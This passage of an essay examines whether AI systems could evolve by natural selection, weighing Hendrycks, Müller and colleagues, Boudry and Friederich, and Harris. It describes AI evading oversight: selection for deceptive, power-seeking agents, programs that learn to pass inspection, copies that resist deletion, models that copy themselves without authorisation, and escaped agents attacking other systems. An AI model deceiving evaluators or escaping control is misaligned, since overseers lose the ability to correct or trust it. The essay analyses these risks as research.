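| Copying what a mind has learned | Years of teaching, with much lost | 80 seconds for a trillion bytes on a fast link |
| Radiation dose survived | 4 to 5 grays kills half of untreated people; some bacteria survive 5,000 | At least 2,000 grays for a hardened space processor |
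| Repair | The human body replaces some 330 billion cells a day | Technicians replace failed parts |

A nerve signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain, and a signal in optical fibre travels 250 kilometres in that time. A machine mind could therefore fill a city and be as closely connected as a brain. But light takes about 43 thousandths of a second to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and a modern chip can complete over a hundred million cycles in that time, so the parts of a planet-sized mind would spend much of their time working separately.

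Brains probably use energy more efficiently than chips, but this is less certain than people often suppose. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and published estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At the low end of that range, the chip is about three times as energy-efficient as the brain. In the middle, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the chip, and at the high end, thousands of times.

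A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. By one published estimate, OpenAI used roughly 1.3 million to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and later models have needed far more. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 only once and could then run any number of copies, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning. Dick makes the same point about machines that build their successors, since each generation can inherit everything the last one knew.

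Copying a program is much easier than copying the machine it runs on. A bacterium can build a copy of itself in about twenty minutes from sugar, water and a few minerals. A modern chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars and depends on suppliers in many countries, all of which employ people. No machine has yet built its own hardware from raw materials. Until one does, machine minds will need organic ones to make and maintain them, as Butler wrote in an 1863 letter.

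Living things also repair themselves far better than machines do. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Dick expects advanced machines to repair and update themselves easily because they are modular. Today's programs can already move to another computer when one fails, which protects a machine's mind as long as somebody keeps supplying working computers.

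Machines do better in space than people, though not better than everything alive. Tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, have survived ten days in open space. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* withstands thousands of grays of radiation by reassembling its broken DNA. But neither can think, and an unprotected person passes out in a vacuum within about fifteen seconds. Reaching the nearest star would take about 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. A machine could be switched off for the journey, while a human crew would need some 3,000 generations to complete it.

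These differences suggest that machines would dominate in space long before they had any physical advantage in a rainforest, because a warm, wet planet suits bodies that grow from the materials around them. Better-equipped machines could still take the planet, but these differences alone don't mean that organic minds must disappear from it.

### The silence of the sky

If old machine civilisations are common and well suited to space, we might expect to have seen one. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why we haven't, a problem now known as Fermi's paradox. According to Dick, the physicist Frank Tipler answered that no other intelligent species has ever existed. Tipler argued that such a species would have sent out self-reproducing probes, often called von Neumann machines, which could colonise the galaxy within a few million years, and no such probes are here. He concluded that scientists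 should stop searching for other intelligent species.

The timescale is plausible. If each probe travels ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light and then spends 500 years building copies of itself, each step takes 600 years. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would take 10,000 steps, or six million years. A civilisation that arose four billion years ago could have done this more than 600 times.

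Other findings make the silence harder to explain. Ćirković (2005), in *Permanence*, cites research showing that Earth-like planets in the galaxy are on average 6.4 billion years old, about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) adds that technology can spread far beyond where and when it began. Signs of technology could therefore be more abundant than signs of life, even if few living worlds ever produce technology.

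Tipler's probes were about as intelligent as people and still under the control of a biological species. Dick replies that truly postbiological minds may have a different psychology. They could live away from planets, communicate with one another in ways we can't easily intercept, and be more interested in receiving signals than in sending them. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) develops this reply, arguing that territoriality and the drive to expand come from our evolutionary past and so may no longer matter to minds with a different origin.

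This answer is possible, but it conflicts with Dick's own principle. He argues that postbiological minds would keep trying to learn more, including about young civilisations like ours, so they would have a strong reason to send probes. If machines can lose the drive to expand, they might also lose the drive to improve their intelligence.

The answer also has to apply to nearly every civilisation. If there are a thousand and each has a 99% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Their choices may not be independent, since similar reasoning could lead them all to stay quiet, but Dick gives no reason why it would.

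The silence is therefore good evidence against Smart's claim that every Earth-like planet produces postbiological life, or at least postbiological life that spreads. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen on a planet that already has computers. If life or intelligence is extremely rare, the sky would be silent even if every civilisation that reached our stage later became artificial. The Scientific American essay mentions another possibility, that most civilisations reach our stage or a later one and then die out. In that case, either few of them last long enough for machines to take over, or the machines die out too.

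### What could follow the machines

Dick makes one of the fullest arguments for a postbiological universe, but he does not claim that AI would be the last stage. He reasons that nothing in the universe stays the same, so postbiological minds would go on evolving. He also mentions a suggestion that "spirit" might emerge from them as something beyond AI, though he doesn't explain what that would be.

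There would be time for more stages. BBVA OpenMind's *Interstellar Travel and Post Humans* points out that the Sun has about six billion years of fuel left, more than it has used so far, and that post-human evolution could last as long as the Darwinian evolution that led to us. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* divides the history of life into six "megatrajectories", from the first cells to the appearance of intelligence and technology, and suggests that postbiological evolution could be the seventh. As with Kurzweil's epochs, the last stage listed is a forecast, and it doesn't rule out later ones.

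Ćirković (2018) gives the most specific account of what might come next. In *Post-postbiological evolution?*, he asks whether the postbiological forms that futurists imagine, such as cyborgs and minds uploaded to computers, are final. He argues that in a broad range of scenarios they reintegrate with the living universe, so the gap between natural and artificial things eventually closes again. He compares the path to a Klein bottle, a closed surface whose inside and outside are the same side. If we follow the outside of the bottle for long enough, we reach the inside without crossing an edge. In the same way, a civilisation might keep moving away from nature and end up as part of it.

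One reason to expect this is that technology that works against its surroundings takes a lot of resources to run. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) starts from the idea that civilisations cannot grow forever, so only those that stop growing survive. Such a civilisation might design its machines to extend or repeat a planet's natural cycles and change them as little as possible. As the novelist Karl Schroeder put it, "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature." This would also explain why we have not detected other civilisations, but the idea is very hard to test because our telescopes would see only a living planet.

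*A World of Views* (2014) places the same blurring earlier, describing the postbiological stage itself as the time when the distinction between natural and artificial breaks down. It predicts that technology will shape future biological structures more than natural evolution does. On that description, machines never replace biology, so there is no replacement to reverse.

The boundary between life and technology may not be very deep. In *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, Likavčan (2026) notes that corals, worms and beavers all change their surroundings, and with them the pressures on their descendants. He argues that technology is a special case of this process, which biologists call niche construction. The line between signs of life and signs of technology then looks like a convention between scientific disciplines. He makes a good case about what astronomers should look for, but whether a planet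 has organic minds still matters a great deal to the people or animals involved.

Ćirković says that anyone writing on this subject can offer only "a few radical speculations". The stage he proposes is not a return to the past. A reef that computes would be alive in some sense, but it might have no place for anything like a human mind.

Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002), which Ćirković analyses in his 2005 paper of the same name, describes a less hopeful end for technological intelligence. In the novel, natural selection keeps intelligence only while it is useful. People no longer have to think about how to throw a stone, and a species that fully mastered physics might no longer have to think about physics. Over millions of years, its conscious members lose out to descendants that simply fit their environment. One character compares this to people who drain a swamp and settle there. Eventually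 a war or a breakdown stops the machinery, and the crocodiles take over again because they only need to swim and eat.

Schroeder wrote about biological species, but a similar process could affect machines. Thinking uses energy, so a probe that only copied itself might spread faster than one that also thought, leaving machines that were no longer intelligent.

Ćirković doubts that this decline is inevitable. A civilisation could build safeguards in "concentric rings", each taking over when those before it fail, and could keep adding more. If five independent safeguards each had a 1% chance of failing in a given century, all five would fail in the same century about once in ten billion centuries. They would be less reliable if one event could disable them all, but Ćirković is right that a system can last a very long time even if each of its parts eventually fails. Ćirković, Dragicevic and Beric-Bjedov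 (2005) followed this up with a paper whose title gives their conclusion, *Adaptationism fails to resolve Fermi's paradox*.

### Organic minds that improve themselves

Organic minds might also improve themselves and so avoid being replaced. The philosopher David Pearce argues this in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), which describes people as "recursively self-improving organic robots" that will learn to edit their own genetic code. Cleverer people would make better editing tools, which would make people cleverer still, much as Good thought intelligent machines would design better ones.

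Pearce accepts that changes passed from parents to children would be slow, and expects the gains to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In the earlier example of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, 25 generations brought a tenfold gain. At 25 years per human generation, that gain would take 625 years. AI systems limited to six generations a year, as under Amodei's proposed 60-day wait, would take just over four years.

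Pearce therefore relies mainly on adults editing their own genes, using AI software to predict the results. This avoids waiting for children to grow up, but the biology is difficult. Pearce describes mice that learned better, but also became more sensitive to pain, after scientists gave them extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor. A person who wanted better learning without the extra sensitivity would need another edit, which might have its own side effects. Proper trials of such changes would take decades because people live so long. Pearce hopes for machines that treat up to 100,000 cells at a time, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so treating all of them would take about 860,000 batches.

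Pearce also concedes that people can copy software without limit, run it on many kinds of hardware, and edit and test it quickly and cheaply. He still expects organic minds to matter because he believes that digital computers are not conscious and that consciousness plays a part in thinking. If he is right, unconscious machines will eventually meet problems they cannot solve. But AI now writes most of the code at one leading laboratory, and nobody has shown that it is conscious, so any such limit must lie beyond that kind of work.

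On speed alone, then, organic self-improvement looks likely to lose to AI. But Pearce thinks biological humanity will probably combine with AI and then change into something else. His proposal may be more important after an intelligence explosion than before it. A superintelligence could presumably understand genes and brains far better than we do. If it wanted organic minds to exist, it could help make ones much more capable than ours. So a change to machine intelligence might make a later return to organic intelligence easier.

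### The chance of going back

A simple model shows why even a small chance of postbiological civilisations becoming biological again matters. Suppose every civilisation is either biological or postbiological. In each century, a biological one has a 1% chance of becoming postbiological, and a postbiological one has a 0.1% chance of going back.

Imagine 1,100 such civilisations, of which 1,000 are postbiological and 100 biological. In an average century, 1% of the 100 go forward, which is one, and 0.1% of the 1,000 go back, which is also one. The numbers stay the same, and the postbiological share is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. From any other starting point, the share moves towards this figure. In general it is

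a/(a + b)

where a is the chance of going forward and b the chance of going back. If b were 0.01%, the share would be 99%. If b were 1%, it would be 50%.

A single civilisation followed for long enough would also spend about 91% of its time in the postbiological state, in stretches averaging 100,000 years, with returns to biology of about 10,000 years between them. Postbiological intelligence would be its usual state, but always a temporary one. If the chances stay constant, that state is permanent only if b is zero.

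We could not tell the difference early on. If all civilisations start out biological, these are the shares that have become postbiological:

| Years | Return chance 0.1% a century | Return chance zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | almost 100% |

Even perfect records of many civilisations over a thousand years would hardly help to show whether the change was permanent.

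The chance of return might also fall over time. If it started at 0.1% per century and halved every century, a postbiological civilisation would have only about a 0.2% chance of ever going back. Ćirković's rings of safeguards could have this effect if a civilisation kept adding to them. The machine stage would then in practice be its last, although return would always remain possible.

The model leaves out extinction, which is permanent. If every civilisation, biological or postbiological, has a 0.01% chance of dying out each century, half will be gone after about 690,000 years, and eventually all of them will be. On these assumptions, the final state has no intelligence of either kind.

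Several things could make it impossible, or nearly impossible, for organic intelligence to return. Organic minds might die out, and the Earth will probably not stay habitable long enough for evolution to produce them again from scratch. Machines could bring them back much sooner if they kept the right records. A human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so storing one would be easy, but somebody would have to want to use it and know how to raise the first children. Machines might also make the planet uninhabitable, for example by removing oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. A singleton could also forbid any return.

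Dependence is another possibility. The bacteria that became parts of complex cells lost most of their genes, and human mitochondria, which descend from them, keep only 37. Janković and colleagues quote three biologists who think this change may have included a "no-going-back moment" but allow that it may not have. The cells have apparently never separated in well over a billion years, yet biologists still can't say when, or whether, separation became impossible.

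If machines spread out in space, a return to organic intelligence would almost certainly happen somewhere eventually, but it would be almost impossible for it to happen everywhere at once. For example, if machines lived independently around a thousand stars, each with a 0.1% chance of return per century, about one system would return in an average century.

The 1% and 0.1% rates are invented, because nobody has measured either. People have had electronic computers for less than a century, which is shorter than a single step of the model, and nobody has observed a postbiological civilisation that could return to being biological.

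## Will AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Dick expects postbiological minds to keep evolving, and in Schroeder's *Permanence* natural selection eventually removes intelligence. Both ideas assume that selection can act on machines. If it can, it might start much sooner, among the AI systems that companies are building now, and change how those systems behave while people still run them.

### Lewontin's three conditions

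Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophy paper of 2025, start from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Differential reproduction: some kinds survive and reproduce more than others.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in whatever makes that difference.

Together these conditions are enough for evolution by natural selection. None of them requires genes or cells, and Darwin applied natural selection to languages.

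AI systems vary. Rival companies train different models, and anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can train it further, merge it with another model or attach an adapter, a small file that changes its behaviour. Agents that run on the same model also differ in their instructions, tools and stored memories. These differences arise mainly because a person or another AI system made changes. Very little of the variation comes from copying errors, because a computer can check a copied file against the original and correct it. Living cells leave at most about one error in every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, but such errors give evolution much of its raw material.

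AI systems also inherit traits. A model made by further training an existing one keeps much of what its parent learned, including unnoticed faults. A company's flagship models inherit less directly from their predecessors, because engineers often train a new one from scratch, though with much of the same data and code. Traits can also pass between unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from different lineages without having to develop the right mutation themselves. A language model might similarly work out what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it.

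Differential reproduction is harder to judge because people do most of the copying. Popular models run in huge numbers of copies, while companies withdraw unpopular ones. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed us unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. Lewontin's conditions do not require that independence. Wheat evolved although farmers sowed it, and viruses evolve although they cannot build the cells that copy them. A program that spread between existing computers could evolve as a virus does, though it would still need people to make the computers.

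Some theorists would relax the conditions further. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce. Doolittle's argument about planets is similar. For AI, this would mean that hard-to-delete systems could become common simply by outlasting the others.

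So present AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions in the same minimal way that wheat does. Whether this matters depends on how fast selection works and what it selects for.

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and reproduces 5% faster per generation than the rest. There is one of it for every 99 others, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05. The variant reaches half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives

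n = ln 99/ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations.

After another 94 generations, it makes up 99%. That many generations take about 31 hours for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes and more than two thousand years for people. AI models limited to six generations a year, as under Amodei's proposal, would need almost 16 years. A program that copied itself every hour would need about four days.

Inspection can reverse the spread of a variant with a 5% advantage. If testers find and delete 5% of its copies in each generation, the ratio of its copies to the others is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, each time, and the variant slowly disappears.

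### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich present it, his argument begins with the competitive pressure Vinge described, which leads companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents work best and let them make more and more decisions. Hendrycks expects the most effective agents to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Those agents get copied, and the next generation descends from them.

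For example, a shop's AI agent might describe products honestly while a rival's agent exaggerates and sells 5% more. If other shops copy whichever agent sells more, exaggeration spreads, even if no shopkeeper meant to deceive anyone.

Cooperation also evolves in nature, but only under certain conditions. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would hold for AI systems far more capable than we are. AI systems are not related to us, and one that outdid people at everything would have little use for our favours. He also expects digital evolution to be very fast, since programs can copy themselves far more quickly than even viruses.

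This argument is more convincing about harm to outsiders than about disobedience. An agent that misleads customers may earn its owner money, so the owner has a reason to copy it. But an owner who finds out that an agent is misleading them will replace it. Selection can therefore produce AI systems that work against the people who choose them only if those people can't tell.

### Breeders and ecosystems

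In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took the argument further in a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as it does in a forest, and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

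Much of today's AI evolution belongs to the breeder scenario. Programmers have used genetic algorithms since the 1960s. In these, a computer generates many possible solutions to a problem, scores them, copies the best ones with small changes and repeats the process. Developers now apply similar methods to the instructions they give models and to the models themselves.

Müller and his co-authors think some newer techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the result does something useful and new. Because the agents write code, an improved agent may also be better at improving agents. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people still set the tests, such as fixing software bugs and solving coding problems,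 and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeding by the paper's own definition. But people no longer design each variant, so they control less of the process than a programmer who writes every change.

Müller and his co-authors think evolution could make AI systems dangerous even if they are less intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

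They also warn that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. Farmers and pet owners selected for traits such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which didn't affect human control. Dog breeders also selected for obedience, which made dogs easier to control than wolves. People have been able to control other species largely because they are more intelligent, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, so each successful generation of AI narrows that gap. Animal breeders haven't faced this problem because they have never produced an animal more intelligent than people.

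Imperfect control can also favor programs that are harder to remove, as antibiotics can favor resistant bacteria. Suppose people regularly try to delete a program that copies itself. Each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a rare variant that is harder to find, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates. Each clean-up therefore makes the variant 50 times more common relative to ordinary copies. A variant that starts as one copy in a million, and would stay that rare without clean-ups, makes up about 11% of the population after three clean-ups and 86% after four.

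Evolvable AI could also change faster than any living thing. As Dick pointed out, machines can pass on everything they have learned, and they could design improvements instead of relying on chance mutations.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose three kinds of safeguard. Regulators would control which systems can replicate. They would also treat variants of a model as genetic material, presumably with rules like those for genetically modified organisms. Developers would change the selection pressures so that deception gives systems no advantage. The HUN-REN Centre adds that human control over reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete. The example of the clean-ups explains why they want such strict control, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Controlling the chips that run large models might provide some of that control instead.

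### What digital organisms have done

The best direct evidence about evolving software comes from digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves inside a virtual computer. The biologist Tom Ray built one such system, Tierra, around 1990. Its programs compete for memory and processor time, and random mutations alter them. Ray wrote a single ancestor, and tens of thousands of different self-copying programs evolved from it. None of them could think, but they evolved strategies that nobody had designed. Some were parasites, which lacked the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs evolved immunity, and new parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites then evolved that exploited the parasites.

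Avida, a later system of the same kind, produced a more troubling result. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to prevent mutations from speeding up reproduction. He set Avida to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while, then started to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they met those inputs. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment. The programs then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards.

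Selection had removed the programs that copied themselves quickly when tested. The programs that remained had no goals and no awareness of the test, so an inspector can breed systems that pass inspection without any person or machine intending to deceive. But a company that chooses every model it copies has much more control than Ofria, who only filtered programs that reproduced by themselves in Avida.

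Tierra and Avida also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is how self-replication begins. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains that experiments with them typically start with replicators that someone wrote by hand, and that many evolutionary experiments build in copying and mutation as short-cuts. Tierra and Avida show what can happen once programs reproduce on their own, but not how likely AI systems are to start doing so. Ray's creatures also could not escape their virtual computer, because they ran only in its special machine language.

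### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that we can infer little from this about how the systems will behave, because evolution can meet those conditions and still be very different from evolution in the wild.

They borrow a tool from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in an imaginary "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a feature that populations have to varying degrees, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits or how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. The textbook cases occupy one region. Their members copy themselves accurately but not perfectly and vary a lot, and small changes usually have small effects. Marginal cases lie further out, such as empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction, and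 most computer viruses, which spread without mutating.

AI lies well away from the textbook cases on several dimensions:

| | Wild animals | Dogs | Today's AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and sex | Mutation and planned matings | Mostly deliberate design and training |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Mostly small | Often large |
| Where traits come from | Parents | Parents | Earlier models, rival companies and published research |
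| Who controls reproduction | No one | Breeders | Companies and users |

The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control and reproduces on its own. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI models are much more thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, which was not the offspring of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

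On this view, Hendrycks's argument shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then predicts selfishness because selection has usually produced it in the wild, where selection is blind. Dog breeding has had a different result. A dog that attacks people may be put down or kept from breeding, so selection has made most dogs less aggressive. But some breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them, so the outcome depends heavily on the breeder. For this reason, Boudry and Friederich do not treat "domesticated" as a synonym for "safe", since an army could breed highly lethal AI systems while fully controlling their reproduction.

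They also argue that competition need not override what people want. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. Security failures before the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to costly legal settlements that helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to weaken its standards.

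This works when buyers and regulators can see failures. A plane crash is hard to hide, and an aircraft doesn't behave differently when an inspector is on board. But Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted. The cars sold well for years before outsiders found out in 2015. Engineers wrote the software deliberately, so this is not a case of evolution, but it shows that a regulated market can reward products for passing tests instead of for being clean.

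Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its makers do not understand how it works. They compare AI developers to breeders before modern genetics, who also did not know how inheritance worked. Such breeding could go wrong, as when new potato varieties proved poisonous, but it did not create animals bent on domination.

They have another objection to the idea that AI systems will evolve to deceive their selectors. A system that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to build up selfishness, each generation must be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. This objection works against deliberate scheming, but it does not rule out every route to deception, because Avida's programs evolved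 something that worked like deception without any selfish plan.

### The exchange of 2026

The PNAS paper criticised this argument, and Boudry replied on his blog. PNAS printed a shorter version of his reply as a commentary, and on 2 July it published an answer from the paper's authors. Boudry responded to that answer in *What Does AI Want?*

Boudry disagrees with Müller and his co-authors about whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. He points out that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength over decades, and that the programs now beat every grandmaster yet are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but a chess program is good only at chess. Developers also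 select AI agents for writing code and operating computers, which are the skills a program would need to copy itself elsewhere. Müller and his co-authors are persuasive about AI gaining the means to escape, and Boudry is persuasive about its lacking a motive, though a criminal or a badly specified task could supply one.

Müller and his co-authors argue that the spread of open models looks more like ecology than farming, because thousands of users with different aims can copy and alter a model. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour models that hold people's attention, and attackers may favour models that break into computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders, just as medieval farmers with varied preferences and no central plan produced varied crops. He compares an AI system built to be addictive to a cigarette, which is harmful because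 people made it that way for profit.

His point about variety holds for traits that some users want and others don't. It is weaker for a trait that helps a system spread with nearly any user, such as making people reluctant to switch it off. Thousands of breeders with different aims could all favour that trait without intending to.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to detect. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. If people used it a million times a day, it could still fail up to 300 times daily. Boudry accepts that breeders probably have to judge AI this way and that doing so carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders have always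 judged animals by their behaviour too. However, every copy of a model shares its hidden faults, so one fault can endanger many more people than a single dog could.

The two sides also mean different things by deception. Müller and his co-authors say that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that it could help a system gain the ability to replicate. Boudry argues that a moth whose wings deceive predators has something at stake, because its genes spread if the trick works. A language model's future copies do not depend in that way on whether it fools anyone, so he thinks it only imitates the deception in its training text. He adds that laboratories retrain models when they find such behaviour. But a false statement can mislead someone whatever produced it. Boudry's distinction also depends on deception bringing no reproductive advantage,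 and it would bring one if people kept the models that deceived them successfully.

Müller and his co-authors appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He blames it for delays to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution, and for suspensions of a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. These examples count against banning useful technology, but they have little bearing on whether to ban the release of programs that copy themselves without supervision. Boudry supports that ban.

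Both sides think blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, and that attempts to wipe out feral systems would breed more resistant ones. Boudry finds it plausible that AI will go feral at some point, through an accident or deliberate release, but he doubts that this is close or that it would end the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, with docile AI systems hunting down feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

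An arms race can still be terrible for one side. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains spread within a few years, but they still killed most infected rabbits. The species survived, which is consistent with Boudry's argument, but it would be a catastrophe if humans survived only after similar losses.

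### How close AI is to going feral

Müller and colleagues cite two recent studies as evidence that the danger may be near. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, language models exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they say these abilities could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

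Copying alone is not enough. If every copy is identical, selection has nothing to choose between. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI agents for five properties:

1. They can replicate or start new instances by themselves.
2. Their instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
3. They have ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging.
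4. Something selects among them, such as rewards, popularity or success in avoiding detection.
5. They have access to the outside world, for instance through web browsers or cloud computers.

An agent with only some of these properties may still be dangerous, but it lacks a complete evolutionary loop. Rana and Singh suggest that developers record each system's ancestry, and that no agent should be able to acquire cloud computing or release itself without supervision. These rules are more practical than complete control over replication, because an auditor could check them one at a time.

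In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as anyone has shown, none of the agents produced altered descendants that inherited the changes and spread faster than the rest, so this was not evolution by natural selection. A similar security failure could start that process if the escaped agents could also copy and modify themselves.

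### A mathematical model of self-designing AI

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems able to redesign themselves would not evolve blindly, because they would choose their own improvements. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) asks how selection would affect such systems.

He begins with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait:

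change in average = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, z′ is the average value among that individual's offspring, f is the individual's fitness (how much it reproduces) and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait reproduce more. The other term measures how offspring differ from their parents in the trait, with more weight given to parents with more offspring.

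The equation helps to separate the effects of testing and retraining. Suppose 10% of AI systems are deceptive and reproduce 25% faster than honest ones. Selection raises their share to about 12%. If developers then retrain the new generation and make a third of the deceptive systems honest, the share falls to about 8%. Boudry's confidence in retraining is reasonable as long as developers remove deception faster than selection spreads it.

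Even in biology, selection does not always make the fittest type the most common. A very fit organism's offspring may do badly if small mutations ruin what made it successful, so a less fit organism that tolerates mutations can leave more descendants in the long run. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

For AI, Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, with fixed probabilities for the designs it might produce. The tree never returns to an earlier program, which is a sensible simplification because the number of possible programs that fit into a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. People cannot control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. Harris's model is therefore a breeder scenario, in which people still control selection.

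In the model, a program's own fitness matters less than how fast its descendants multiply. For example, program A might triple its numbers in one generation, after which its descendants only replace themselves, while program B only replaces itself at first but has descendants that grow by 20% a generation. A's lineage stays ahead for six generations after the first, but after fifty, B's is about 3,000 times as large. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the "lineage exponent", which here is 1 for A and 1.2 for B. He proves that, when these long-run rates exist, a lineage with a lower exponent than the whole population's shrinks towards a zero share of the population.

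He also proves that fitness need not increase. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness can fall to zero. If every program instead has at least some minimum chance, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself, long-run growth is at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach. This guarantees little when η is small. With η at 10% and a highest fitness of 2, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2, which would allow a rapid decline.

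The result changes under a stronger condition that Harris calls η-locking, which requires every program to have some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself, whose descendants stay the same. A good design can then last indefinitely, because it only has to be locked in once. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's fitness approaches the highest value any design can reach.

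Fitness may not be the same as usefulness to people. Suppose evaluators give computing power according to a score that adds an AI system's real ability to its success in deceiving them. A system with an ability of 8 and a deception score of 3 would total 11 and receive more computing power than an honest system with an ability of 10. Harris proves that when deception adds to fitness in this way, selection over many generations will produce systems that are both able and deceptive. He also shows that if there is no limit to how harmful a system can be, catastrophes remain possible even when fitness reaches its maximum.

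Boudry and Friederich saw no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over generations while people controlled reproduction. Harris describes conditions under which it would, but he assumes that deception helps systems reproduce, which Boudry and Friederich dispute. If developers catch and delete enough deceptive systems, selection works against deception.

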